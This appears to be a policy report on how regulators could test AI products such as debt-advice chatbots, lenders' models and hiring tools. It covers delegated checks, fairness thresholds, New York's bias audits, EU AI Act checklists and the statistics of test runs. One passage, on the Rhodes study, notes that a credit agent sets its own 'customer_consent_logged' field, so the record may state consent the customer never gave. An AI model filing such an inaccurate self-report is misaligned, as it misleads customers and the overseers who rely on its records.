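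Testing on the developer's premises can protect the model's weights, because the evaluators use the company's machines and leave with their results but no copy of the model. However, the company may be able to see the test questions and train its next version on them. The regulator could keep some questions back for a later test, or the company could load the model onto a machine controlled by a body that both sides trust. A confidential file of the kind the FDA has suggested would let a regulator read training records that the developer's customers cannot see.

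In its 2025 plan for the AI assurance industry, quoted by Hurel and colleagues, the British government acknowledged that assessors "struggle to access the information they need". It blamed commercial secrecy, security and privacy risks, and the lack of established practice at AI companies. Better security would help with most of these problems, but a company that simply doesn't want to cooperate will do so only if the law or its customers require it.

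### Who should run the tests?

A regulator could test products itself, review firms' own tests, rely on accredited third-party assessors, or send the work to a public laboratory shared by all regulators.

| Who tests | Cost | Expertise | Independence | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sector regulator | High for the public, with much duplication between regulators | Strong on the sector, often weak on AI | High | Slow without many more staff |
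| The firm, with the regulator reviewing | Low for the public | Best knowledge of the product, sometimes poor knowledge of a supplier's model | Low | Fast |
| Accredited third-party assessors | Mostly paid by firms | Potentially strong, but uneven in a young industry | Depends on who chooses and pays them | Fast once there are enough of them |
| A central public laboratory | High to set up, lower for each test | Strong on models, weak on sectors | High | Fast for shared models, with possible queues for individual products |

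Firms will have to do most of the routine testing, because only they can test every small change before it reaches customers. But they may choose easy tests. Smakman and Davies (2024) conclude in *New rules?*, an Ada Lovelace Institute report on medicines, finance and climate regulation in Britain, that voluntary or industry-led checks cannot replace oversight by a regulator with real enforcement powers. They also want regulators and independent bodies to lead the development of tests. A common set of test conversations, written by the FCA and run by banks, would fit that advice, especially if the FCA repeated a sample without warning.

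A central laboratory makes sense because specialists are scarce. The sectors that use AI don't naturally have people who understand the models, according to the Royal Statistical Society. If thirteen regulators each recruited a team, they would compete with one another and with AI companies for the same few candidates. But a laboratory is useful only if it can get access to the models and someone acts on its results, and the AI Security Institute is assured of neither. In September 2026 the White House asked leading developers to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews, Cavanaugh and Camilleri report, and access resumed only after 17 days. The Ada Lovelace Institute has complained that the AI Security Institute's work is disconnected from regulatory action, according to MLex.

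In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including the lack of statutory powers to access models and the lack of independent checks on companies' safety claims. Ministers may be starting to address the lack of access powers. In October, Smith (2026) reported in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that they had proposed a clause in a cybersecurity bill that would let the government inspect AI companies and test their platforms.

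### Licensed private regulators

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes a more radical answer to the shortage of staff, in which governments would set goals for AI and license private companies to regulate on their behalf. Gillian Hadfield was then a University of Toronto professor who also worked with OpenAI, and Jack Clark worked at Anthropic. They think governments lack the technical skill to turn their goals into detailed rules, while industry has the skill but voters can't hold it to account.

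For debt chatbots, the government might set a maximum rate of unsuitable advice. Several private regulators would apply for licences by showing that their methods could keep banks below that rate. Each bank would have to hire a licensed regulator but could switch to another. The regulator might write rules, fine the bank or build software to sample the chatbot's conversations. The government would audit the results and could suspend or revoke the licence of a regulator whose banks kept giving bad advice. Private regulators would compete on price and convenience, but the government would hold them all to the same minimum standard.

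Competition would give private regulators a reason to invest in better testing tools. A company that found a cheaper way to detect bad advice could sell it to many banks, perhaps in many countries. Hadfield and Clark also suggest that the government might oversee five or ten private regulators instead of 1,000 AI companies. They doubt that public bodies can recruit top engineers or give them enough incentive to invent new methods. The AI Security Institute has since recruited better than they expected, although it is easier to staff one prestigious institute than a dozen regulators.

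Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that if only two or three companies make a product, there may be too little business to support competing regulators. They also warn that a private regulator might help a client cheat in order to keep its business, and that the government might fail to fund its own oversight because the private regulators appear to be doing the job. Measurement could be a further problem. If the FCA cannot tell whether a bank's customers got good debt advice, it cannot tell whether the bank's private regulator is any good either. Under the proposal, the government would run fewer tests but would still need people who know how to run them.

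### Independent assurance in 2026

More recent proposals give the government a more direct role. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants federal examiners to test the largest AI developers' models and inspect their safety practices from the start. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* argues that the government should do this because no healthy market of independent verifiers exists today. If enough accredited verifiers appeared later, the government and a verifier chosen by the developer would each examine the developer for every type of risk. Eventually, a verifier assigned by the government could take over most of the government's examinations.

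ARI says a verifier could decide whether a developer follows its published safety plan, but only the government could decide whether the plan is good enough. For the debt chatbot, an outside assessor could check that the bank ran all 1,000 conversations and marked them correctly, while the FCA decided whether 98% was an adequate score.

The blueprint also includes rules meant to keep verifiers independent of the companies they check. Developers would pay into a fund run by the regulator, and the regulator would pay verifiers from it. No verifier could earn more than a set share of its income from one developer, and verifiers would rotate. A favorable report would never protect a developer from lawsuits. The government would permanently carry out some examinations itself in every field, so that its staff kept their skills and could repeat a verifier's work.

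These safeguards are sensible, but ARI designed them for a handful of companies that spend at least $100 million a year on training AI models. A small lender could not pay for two examinations of its chatbot. Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose a cheaper system for ordinary products. The AI Security Institute would help to write requirements for assurance firms, and the UK Accreditation Service would accredit the firms that met them, as it already does for testing laboratories. Banks could then choose from a list of accredited firms. Accreditation would show that a firm was competent, but the bank would still choose and pay its own examiner unless the FCA added something like ARI's fund.

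### Delegated checks on the Boeing 737 MAX

Aircraft certification shows how delegation can fail. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, has long let manufacturers' employees do part of the checking on its behalf. Boeing paid the employees who checked its aircraft, and the FAA supervised them. The advantage was that Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft far better than government staff could.

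Boeing equipped the 737 MAX with software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down automatically and relied on a single sensor at a time. During development, Boeing made the software more powerful and extended it to flight at low speeds. Faulty sensor data triggered it on a flight in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

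The US transportation department's inspector general reported in 2021 that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of its MCAS software until after the first crash. In a settlement with prosecutors that year, Boeing also admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the software. Hadfield and Clark treat the case as a cautionary tale. They describe FAA oversight as badly underfunded and note that government inspectors had repeatedly warned about this before the crashes.

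The Boeing case is strongest as evidence against letting firms test themselves while a weak regulator reviews the paperwork. It doesn't prove that delegation always fails, because American airliners had an excellent safety record for years under much the same system. Boeing's checkers also differed from the private regulators that Hadfield and Clark propose, who would work for separate companies and could lose their licences.

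The 737 MAX also shows why it can be hard to judge private regulators by results. The plane had carried passengers for about 17 months before its first crash, so a government that looked only at fatal accidents would have found none until then. Poor debt advice is common enough for an audit to find it, so results could be a reasonable guide there. When failures are rare and catastrophic, the regulator has to understand the design and notice when it changes. Updates to an AI model pose a similar problem to Boeing's change to MCAS, but they come far more often. The FCA could delegate most chatbot testing, but it would still need a few people able to ask why a new version behaves differently.

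### One model, many uses

Foundation models strengthen the case for a central laboratory because many products depend on a few suppliers. If 13 regulators each negotiated access with four developers, they would need 52 agreements, while one laboratory would need four. The laboratory could check each new version of a model for weaknesses that matter in every field, such as misunderstanding broken English or giving different answers to the same question in different words, and warn all the regulators at once. Some of the tools already exist. Several other national institutes use Inspect, the AI Security Institute's free testing software, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri.

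But a good test result would not show whether a bank, hospital or tax office was using the model safely. Stephenson told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the British tax authority had used AI to look for people who claimed child benefit after leaving the country. In 63% of the cases, she said, they had not left permanently. Some might have come home across the land border between the Republic of Ireland and Northern Ireland, and others had never taken their flight. Months of laboratory testing could have missed these gaps in the travel data, which someone who knew how people travel to and from Northern Ireland might have spotted quickly.

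Sectors also differ in which mistakes they can tolerate. A model that leaves out a detail once in 200 summaries may be fine for a bank's internal memos but dangerous for a list of a patient's allergies. The laboratory can measure how often the model omits details, but the health regulator has to judge the risk to patients and test the hospital's whole system, including whether a nurse would notice a missing allergy.

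The laboratory could keep a set of cases from each regulator and run them all whenever a developer released a new version. The FCA's 1,000 debt conversations would then give early warning of problems before any bank switched to the new model. Each bank would repeat them on its own chatbot, with its own instructions and data. This would take the AI Security Institute well beyond security research. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that even supporting assurance firms would require a political decision to widen its mandate, and warn against overstretching its technical staff. The regulators would therefore need to supply the debt advisers, nurses and teachers who write the cases, and the government would need to pay for more engineers to run them.

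## How does a principle become a test?

The debt advisers, nurses and teachers who write a regulator's test cases have to know which answers pass, and they can't work that out from a principle like "fairness" alone. Someone has to turn the principle into something countable, set a pass mark, and decide what happens to a product that falls short.

### From principle to verdict

Hiring is a useful example, because American regulators have been putting numbers on it for decades. For a tool that reads job applications and picks people to interview, the chain from principle to verdict might look like this:

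| Link | For the hiring tool | Technical or a value judgement? | Who should settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principle | AI should not discriminate unfairly | Value judgement | Parliament or ministers |
| Property | The tool picks women and men at similar rates | Value judgement | The regulator, after public consultation |
| Measure | The women's selection rate divided by the men's | Both | The regulator, once statisticians have explained what each measure misses |
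| Test cases | Last year's applicants, job by job | Mostly technical | Statisticians and recruitment specialists |
| Acceptance threshold | At least 0.8 | Value judgement | The regulator |
| Decision rule | Below 0.8, the employer must justify the tool or stop using it | Mostly a value judgement | The regulator, within its legal powers |

A statistician can work out how many applicants the test needs and whether a gap is too large to be due to chance, but not how large a gap is tolerable, because that depends on how much a rejected applicant's loss matters compared with the employer's costs. Choosing the test cases also involves some judgement, because the tool can't fail for treating disabled applicants badly unless someone decides to count them separately.

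The sector regulator should set the threshold and publish it with its reasons so that people can object. If it doesn't, the vendor will set the threshold, probably without telling anyone. Employers and software vendors should not set it, because a strict threshold costs them money, while most of the harm from a lax one falls on other people. The engineers who run the tests have no mandate to set it. Parliament does, but it cannot debate a number for every product.

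Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply for a job, and the tool selects 30 of the women and 50 of the men. Dividing the lower selection rate (30%) by the higher (50%) gives an impact ratio of 0.6. Under the American "four-fifths rule", federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, so this tool would attract attention, but it would not automatically be illegal. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on discrimination at work, has called the rule "merely a rule of thumb" (quoted in Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, *Auditing the Audits*, 2025). An employer can still defend the tool by showing that it selects for something the job requires.

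The ratio alone can mislead. If only ten women and ten men had applied, and the tool had picked three of the women and five of the men, the ratio would again be 0.6, but the gap could easily be due to chance. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) therefore counts adverse impact only where the ratio is below 0.8 and the gap is statistically significant. The study examined recommendations from pymetrics, a vendor whose tool many employers use. When all positions were combined, every racial group's ratio was above 0.8. But the study argues that each position needs its own analysis, because a tool that recommended only men as doctors and only women as nurses could look balanced overall.

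The four-fifths rule may soon stop being federal policy. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, and in June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines depend on an unconstitutional reading of the Civil Rights Act. The law firm Ogletree reported in July that the EEOC planned to rescind them, with a final rule projected for November and an effective date in January 2027. By October the proposal had gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The arithmetic of selection rates has not changed, but a new administration disagrees about whether unequal rates should count against an employer, which is a value judgement.

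### Why fairness measures conflict

Similar selection rates are only one idea of fairness. Another is that the tool should be equally accurate for everyone, but "equally accurate" has several meanings, and a tool usually can't satisfy all of them. In 2017 the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published an identity that shows why. Her subject was tools that predict reoffending, but it applies equally to a lender's model that flags applicants who are likely to default:

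FPR = [p/(1−p)] × [(1−PPV)/PPV] × (1−FNR)

The symbols describe one group of applicants at a time:

- p is the base rate, the share of the group who would default if they got a loan.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged applicants who would default.
- FNR, the false-negative rate, is the share of would-be defaulters whom the model fails to flag.
- FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of good payers whom the model wrongly flags.

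Suppose the model has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.3 in each of two groups of 3,000 applicants. Suppose also that 20% of applicants in group A would default, and 40% in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 600 | 1,200 |
| Would repay | 2,400 | 1,800 |
| Would-be defaulters whom the model flags (70%) | 420 | 840 |
| Everyone the model flags (so that 60% of flags are right) | 700 | 1,400 |
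| Good payers whom the model flags | 280 | 560 |
| False-positive rate | 280 ÷ 2,400 = 11.7% | 560 ÷ 1,800 = 31.1% |

The lender can truthfully say that it treats the groups alike, because flagged applicants are equally likely to default in both groups and the model catches the same share of defaulters in each. But a good payer in group B is more than two and a half times as likely to be wrongly refused as a good payer in group A.

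Bringing group B's false-positive rate down to 11.7% would mean giving up one of the other two equalities. If 60% of flags in group B were still correct, the model would miss about 74% of the group's defaulters instead of 30%. If the model still caught 70% of them, 80% of its flags in group B would have to be correct, compared with 60% in group A. A flag would then be weaker evidence of default in group A than in group B, and refused applicants in group A could complain about the difference.

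A better model reduces the harm but doesn't remove the conflict. With a PPV of 0.9 and an FNR of 0.1, the false-positive rates would fall to 2.5% in group A and 6.7% in group B. Far fewer good payers would lose out, but group B's rate would still be about 2.7 times group A's, because that ratio depends only on the groups' default rates. The groups can match on all three measures only if they default at the same rate or the model never wrongly flags a good payer.

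Selection rates add another conflict. A lender with a perfect model would approve exactly the people who would repay, 80% of group A and 60% of group B. The impact ratio would be 0.75, which is below the four-fifths threshold.

Base rates also need checking. A lender sees defaults only among people it lent to, so it has to guess how the people it refused would have done. Group B may also default more often because lenders have charged its members higher interest. Some people would take that as a reason to insist on similar approval rates, while others would say that lending to people who can't repay doesn't help them. A regulator could reasonably choose either, and might choose differently for mortgages and for job interviews. It would help if the regulator named one measure for the pass mark and required firms to report the others, so that everyone could see how far the choice had worsened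 them.

### New York City's bias audits

New York City has tried requiring a measurement without setting a threshold. Local Law 144, which the City Council passed in 2021 and the city has enforced since July 2023, covers automated tools that employers use to hire or promote people. An employer must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

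For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. For a tool that gives each candidate a score, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. No result counts as a fail under Local Law 144, so an employer could publish an impact ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool, although the employer might face a claim under ordinary discrimination law.

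The measure for scores has a weakness of its own. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, argue that it cannot reliably detect bias because it ignores how scores are spread above and below the median. For example, half the men and half the women might score above it while men take all of the top 10% of places. An employer that interviewed only the top 10% would then see no women, and the audit would report a perfect ratio of 1. (Filippi and colleagues worked for Holistic AI, a company that sells these audits, but the point is easy to verify.)

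Few employers have published audit reports or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching for every audit published up to early November 2024 and found 116 audits in 44 reports. These covered about 2% of the Fortune 500.

The other 98% were not necessarily breaking the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on nothing else, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule a human decision. An employer that says its recruiters give the score and the CV equal weight can decide that the law does not apply, and outsiders can't easily tell whether it is right.

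The audits that did appear were often hard to interpret. Gerchick and colleagues, some of whom work for the American Civil Liberties Union, a campaigning group, found at least one impact ratio below 0.8 in 53% of them. More than half also contained a ratio above 1, which should be impossible because the rules require auditors to divide by the rate of the most-selected group. Auditors disagreed about which groups to compare. Some used "test data" instead of records of real applicants, and in at least one case the scores came from a random number generator. Auditors may also pool data from several employers, so a company can publish an audit with little or no information about its own hiring.

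Missing data was an even bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex. Suppose a tool selects 40 of the 100 applicants who say they are Black, and 50% of white applicants. The impact ratio is 0.8. If another 50 applicants left the question blank and all of them were Black, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.53 to 1.2, depending on how many of them the tool selected. Using this extreme assumption for each group in turn, Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the published ratios could be below 0.8. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the figure was 28%. Under either assumption, many of the audits could not firmly establish whether the tool passed or failed.

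The city did little to correct any of this. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied on complaints, but 75% of the calls that the comptroller's staff made to the city's helpline about hiring tools never reached the department. The department found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

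The department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including interviews with employers and demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department also now has more money and staff, and a new research and analytics division. The law allows penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day, so fines could add up quickly if the department chose to enforce it.

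A pass mark of 0.8 would have given the audits consequences, but it would also have given employers another reason to decide that their tools were exempt, and auditors another reason to choose flattering data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules leave the auditor to decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. A regulator copying the law should probably settle those questions and set up a public register of which employers use which tools before setting a pass mark. Some professional auditors already do more than the law requires. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), by a group that conducts these audits, treats checks on governance and risk assessment as prerequisites for the statistics.

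### Turning the EU AI Act into checks

The EU AI Act covers far more than bias, so turning its requirements into tests takes much more work. The most detailed attempt by researchers is *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025), by Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues at public research institutes in Luxembourg and Sweden. It groups the Act's duties for high-risk systems under 11 requirements, such as human oversight, robustness and record-keeping. It then divides these into 48 narrower requirements and attaches 66 checks, drawn from technical standards, an auditors' manual, data protection law and scientific papers.

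Each check is either a control or a test. A control examines how an organisation works, such as whether someone has written down who is responsible for the system, while a test examines how the system behaves, such as whether its confidence scores match how often it is right. Each check also has a label showing whether it covers the data, the model, the firm's processes or the finished product. An assessor reviewing a lender's credit-scoring model could use these labels to see that she had plenty of evidence about the firm's processes and almost none about the finished product.

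Of the 66 checks, 53 are controls and only 13 are tests. In some of those tests, the assessor just confirms that somebody else did the testing. In the main fairness test, the assessor must "verify that fairness metrics are applied across protected groups", but the test doesn't specify a metric or an acceptable result. The lender with false-positive rates of 11.7% and 31.1% could therefore pass by calculating and filing those two figures.

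Buscemi and colleagues left the numbers out because they wanted a structure that different sectors could fill in. That is sensible for a law that covers both exam marking and border control. They illustrated the method on software that detects cyberattacks inside vehicles made by Scania, a Swedish truck company. In this example, fairness in the data meant a balanced mix of attack types, which is useful engineering but has little to do with discrimination. The example shows that an assessor can fill in the list for a real product, but it does not test whether two assessors would reach the same verdict or whether the checks find faults the company had missed.

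### Standards for firms and standards for models

Technical standards could in principle supply the missing measures and thresholds. Committees of experts, many of them from industry, write these standards through bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). But most well-known AI standards cover how a firm manages its work rather than how well its model performs.

ISO/IEC 42001, a management standard published in 2023, requires a firm to have an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks, keep records and correct its mistakes. The FCA could learn something from a certificate about how well a lender is run, but not whether the lender's model wrongly refuses 31% of good payers in one group.

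A performance standard specifies a result. The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, which Buscemi and colleagues list as a source, are a good example. They start from the principle that disabled people should be able to use websites, and end in rules such as a minimum contrast ratio of 4.5 to 1 between ordinary text and its background. Anyone can measure that ratio in seconds. Setting the threshold still took a value judgement, because some people with poor eyesight need more contrast, but the committee made that judgement openly and once for everybody.

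AI has few equivalents. Other ISO documents cover bias, data quality and the robustness of neural networks. They help testers choose and calculate measures, but they don't specify how large a gap between groups is acceptable in lending. The AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) doesn't either. It is voluntary, high-level guidance on how an organisation should identify, measure and manage its risks.

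The European standards matter more legally, because a provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the part of the AI Act it covers. A joint committee of two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, is writing the standards. In December 2025 the committee had not finished, and Buscemi and colleagues listed the standards on risk management and quality management as drafts. Because both of those are about management, regulators shouldn't assume that the finished set will contain a pass mark for a credit-scoring model, even if it is ready before the high-risk rules start in December 2027.

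A general standard could hardly contain a threshold, since sectors differ in the mistakes they can tolerate. A sensible division of labour would have standards bodies define the measures, so that every lender calculates a false-positive rate in the same way, and sector regulators set the thresholds. Under one proposal, authorities would set a numerical limit on the failure rate. Standards committees have the expertise to define measures, but they are badly placed to set thresholds because rejected borrowers, unlike companies, can't afford to send people to years of meetings.

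### Which rules can a machine check?

A computer can enforce only some of a regulator's rules, even when they are detailed. Suppose a firm must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. A few lines of code can check whether the firm met the deadline, but no fixed procedure can settle whether a conflict is "material", because someone has to weigh its importance.

Sorting rules this way by hand is manageable for one debt chatbot but much harder for a firm whose AI agents take thousands of actions a day under rules from several regulators. Such a firm may be tempted to let an AI model do the sorting. Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, tested how well that works. He took rules from six sources, including the EU AI Act, guidance from the American securities industry's self-regulator, and the rules for a credit agent already in use, and split them into 832 single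 conditions. Four models from three companies then judged whether a fixed check could settle each condition or whether it needed judgement. With variations in the instructions and wording, this produced about 22,000 answers.

The models agreed almost perfectly on the easy cases but disagreed widely on regulatory text. Out of 231 conditions, GPT-4o classified 41 as machine-checkable and Llama 3.1 classified 145. A firm can't solve this by choosing one reliably cautious model, because GPT-4o became the least cautious of the four on the credit agent's rules.

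The credit agent had 73 conditions, 24 of which needed judgement. All four models wrongly classified some of those 24 as suitable for a fixed check. Claude Opus made this mistake least often, on 7 conditions, while GPT-4o made it on 17. A newer reasoning model that Rhodes added later did worse, with 22. Requiring all four models to agree helped only a little. They all classified the same 41 of the 73 conditions as suitable for a fixed check, but 7 of those needed judgement.

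Overclaiming, where a model sends a question of judgement to a fixed check, is the more dangerous mistake because the check returns a definite "pass" and nobody looks at the question again. Sending a simple date comparison to a human only wastes some of the firm's time.

Rhodes suggests that the credit agent's rules misled the models because they looked mechanical. Under one rule, the agent must not set the field "customer_consent_logged" to true without the customer's explicit consent. The field is easy to read, but the agent fills it in, so checking it would confirm only that the agent claimed to have consent. To find out whether the customer consented, someone has to read the conversation and judge what she meant.

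Rhodes proposes writing the check and experimenting on it instead of relying on a model's assessment. The check may use only records that the agent cannot alter. Its answer must change when a relevant fact changes, but not when only the wording does. The method cut the number of wrongly automated conditions in the credit agent's rules from 7 to 3, but it also cut the total number automated from 41 to 20, so the error rate fell only from 17% to 15%. Rhodes reports that the method missed his target.

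The sample is small. All 73 conditions come from one credit agent, and only 24 need judgement, so the 95% confidence intervals for the models' error rates are about 35 percentage points wide. The count of 24 also depends on including 20 conditions that the agent's owners marked as needing both a fixed check and judgement. Without them only four remain, of which GPT-4o got three wrong and Opus one. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 are old, and the best models of late 2026 might do better, although the newer model's result is not encouraging. The study is reasonable evidence that models tend to overclaim on rules like these, but it doesn't reliably measure how often.

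When regulators write a rule, they should specify which parts a program may check and which parts need a person. In its debt rules, the FCA could let a program check whether the chatbot quoted the interest rate in the customer's contract, but require a person to judge whether it showed "due consideration". Firms would then be less likely to automate a judgement by mistake, and the FCA would find out how much of its rulebook it could test cheaply.

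## How much does a passed test show?

Once a regulator has defined which answers are harmful, testers can count them in test conversations. If a debt chatbot gives no harmful answers in 3,000 conversations, the result puts an upper limit on how often it can fail, but doesn't prove that it is safe. That limit is looser than most people would guess. This section assumes that the testers drew their cases fairly from real use, which is hard to do in practice.

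### How many clean tests does it take?

If the chatbot's true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent conversations all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. At a failure rate of 1 in 100, a run of 100 clean conversations would still happen 37% of the time, so it would be weak evidence against that rate. A run of 299 would happen less than 5% of the time, so by the usual convention, testers who see one can rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100 or worse "at 95% confidence".

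For any other failure rate, they need (1 − p)ⁿ to be 0.05 or less. Taking logarithms gives the number of tests:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

The top of the fraction is about −3. When p is small, the bottom is very close to −p, so n is roughly 3/p. Conversely, after n tests with no failures, the highest failure rate still compatible with the results (the confidence bound) is about 3/n.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests needed | Shortcut (3/p) | Cost of marking by hand |
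|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 300 | £9,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 3,000 | £92,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 30,000 | £920,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 2,995,731 | 3,000,000 | £92 million |

The costs are based on about 23 minutes of specialists' time per conversation at £80 an hour, as in the earlier estimate for a debt chatbot. Supporting a claim ten times stronger costs ten times as much.

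Common failures take far fewer test cases to measure than rare ones. A medical regulator might want to distinguish an app that sends 92% of heart attack patients to hospital from one that sends 88%. About 360 heart attack cases would be enough if the regulator accepted a 5% risk of passing the worse app and a 20% risk of failing the better one.

### What 3,000 clean answers leave open

The debt chatbot gave no harmful answers in 3,000 tests, so the 95% upper confidence bound on its rate of harmful answers is 3/3,000, or about 0.1%. If the bank's customers have two million conversations with it a year, the result is consistent with about 2,000 harmful answers a year, but also with 20 or none. A bank would probably rather publish "no harmful answers in 3,000 tests" than "no more than about 2,000 harmful answers a year, at 95% confidence", although both describe the same result.

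The 95% means that a chatbot with a failure rate of 0.1% or worse would get through the test cleanly at most one time in 20. It does not mean that there is a 95% chance that the failure rate is below 0.1%. Repeating the test raises the chance of a clean run. If the true rate is exactly 0.1%, a bank that runs the test ten times, with fresh questions each time, has a 40% chance of at least one clean run. It could then send that run to the regulator without mentioning the others. The regulator should therefore require firms to register each test before they run it.

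A test that allows no failures can also reject good products. A chatbot with a failure rate of 0.05%, half the limit, would give at least one harmful answer in 3,000 tests about 78% of the time. A longer test that allows a few failures is fairer. With about 17,000 tests and up to ten harmful answers allowed, this chatbot would pass roughly three times in four, while one at the 0.1% limit would still pass only one time in 20. The regulator has to set the number of allowed failures beforehand, because otherwise the bank will ask to raise it whenever its chatbot exceeds it.

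The same method works for results that include failures. If a chatbot gave 20 bad replies in 1,000, the upper confidence bound on its rate of bad replies would be about 2.9%. That is well within a 5% limit, but it could still mean 58,000 bad replies a year.

### Groups, graders and near-copies

Checking groups of customers separately takes many more tests. If the FCA wanted the same 0.1% bound for each of ten groups, it would need 3,000 clean tests from each group and 30,000 in all. Dividing the original 3,000 among them would give each group 300 tests and a bound of 1%. A small group needs as many tests as a large one, because the number depends on the failure rate the testers want to rule out, not on the size of the group. Regulators with little money will therefore have to choose which groups to test separately.

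The test also depends on the grader, whether a person or an AI model, recognising harmful answers. If the grader catches only 80% of them, a run with no detected harmful answers shows only that 0.8 × p is at most 0.1%. The upper bound on p rises to 0.125%, or 2,500 harmful answers a year, and lowering it to 0.1% again takes 3,750 tests.

The grader's 80% catch rate also has to be estimated. Having specialists re-mark 200 randomly chosen conversations would reveal little about it, because at a failure rate of 0.1% those conversations would probably contain no harmful answers for the grader to miss. Planting answers that the testers already know are harmful would work better. If the grader caught 80 out of 100, its true catch rate could still be as low as 72%, which would put the bound on the failure rate at about 0.14%. Even that may be optimistic, since planted answers are likely to be more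 obvious than real ones.

Near-copies among the test cases loosen the bound much more. Writing cases takes time, so testers often write a template and use software to vary the names, sums of money and wording. Suppose the 3,000 conversations came from 300 templates with ten variants each. A chatbot that handles one variant well will probably handle the other nine well, so they add less information than nine unrelated cases would.

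Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, which is 1 + (m − 1) × ρ. The number of variants per template is m, and ρ is the correlation between their results, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are always the same. With ten variants and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so the chatbot has in effect passed 3,000 / 5.5, or about 545, independent tests. The bound rises to 0.55%, or 11,000 harmful answers a year. Accounting for the 80% grader as well raises it to 0.69%, or about 13,700 answers.

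The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption, and a test without failures can't check it because every result is the same. Testers would have to estimate it from milder faults or from an earlier version of the chatbot. Correlation weakens even a well-funded test. The 1,000-conversation test that might cost a regulator £100,000 consists of 200 written cases with four variants of each. At a correlation of 0.5, it counts as about 333 independent tests, and a run without failures would leave an upper bound of 0.9% on the failure rate. Using customers' own conversations, with the names removed, would be a cheaper way to get independent cases than asking specialists to write thousands more.

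### Failures too rare to test for

A bank can reasonably test for failure rates of 1 in 1,000, and perhaps 1 in 10,000. Aircraft computers have to fail far less often. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers a system that may have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for an average of ten billion hours before failing, so waiting for one failure would take about 1.14 million years with one computer, or 114 years with 10,000 running side by side. Butler and Finelli thought testers could rarely afford more than ten because such systems were so expensive. Even if testers did observe one failure, it would give only a very rough estimate of the rate.

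Running the tests faster helps only with some systems. A flight computer might process ten inputs a second, so a one-in-a-billion chance of failure per flight becomes a limit of about three failures in a million billion inputs. If each test also takes a tenth of a second, testing takes as long as flying the aircraft. If a system received only one input a day, testers working at the same speed would need about 16 months. But Butler and Finelli warned that systems that receive inputs less often usually take longer to work out each answer, and that testers also have to check whether the answers are right. Marking 3,000 debt chatbot conversations by hand, for example, takes more than 1,000 hours.

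Fixing faults as they appear does not solve the problem either. The easiest faults to find are the ones that cause the most failures, so each later fault takes longer to find and fixing it improves reliability less. Using data from an experimental program, Butler and Finelli projected that its developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required failure rate, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

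Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by a different method. If the only evidence for trusting a program is that it has run for t₀ hours without failing, they calculate that its chance of lasting another t hours is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without failure, there is an even chance that it will fail within the next 1,000. For an even chance of surviving another billion hours, it must already have run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without failing.

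For the debt chatbot, the formula gives an even chance that the first harmful answer will come within 3,000 conversations after release. At two million conversations a year, the bank's customers would reach that number in about 13 hours.

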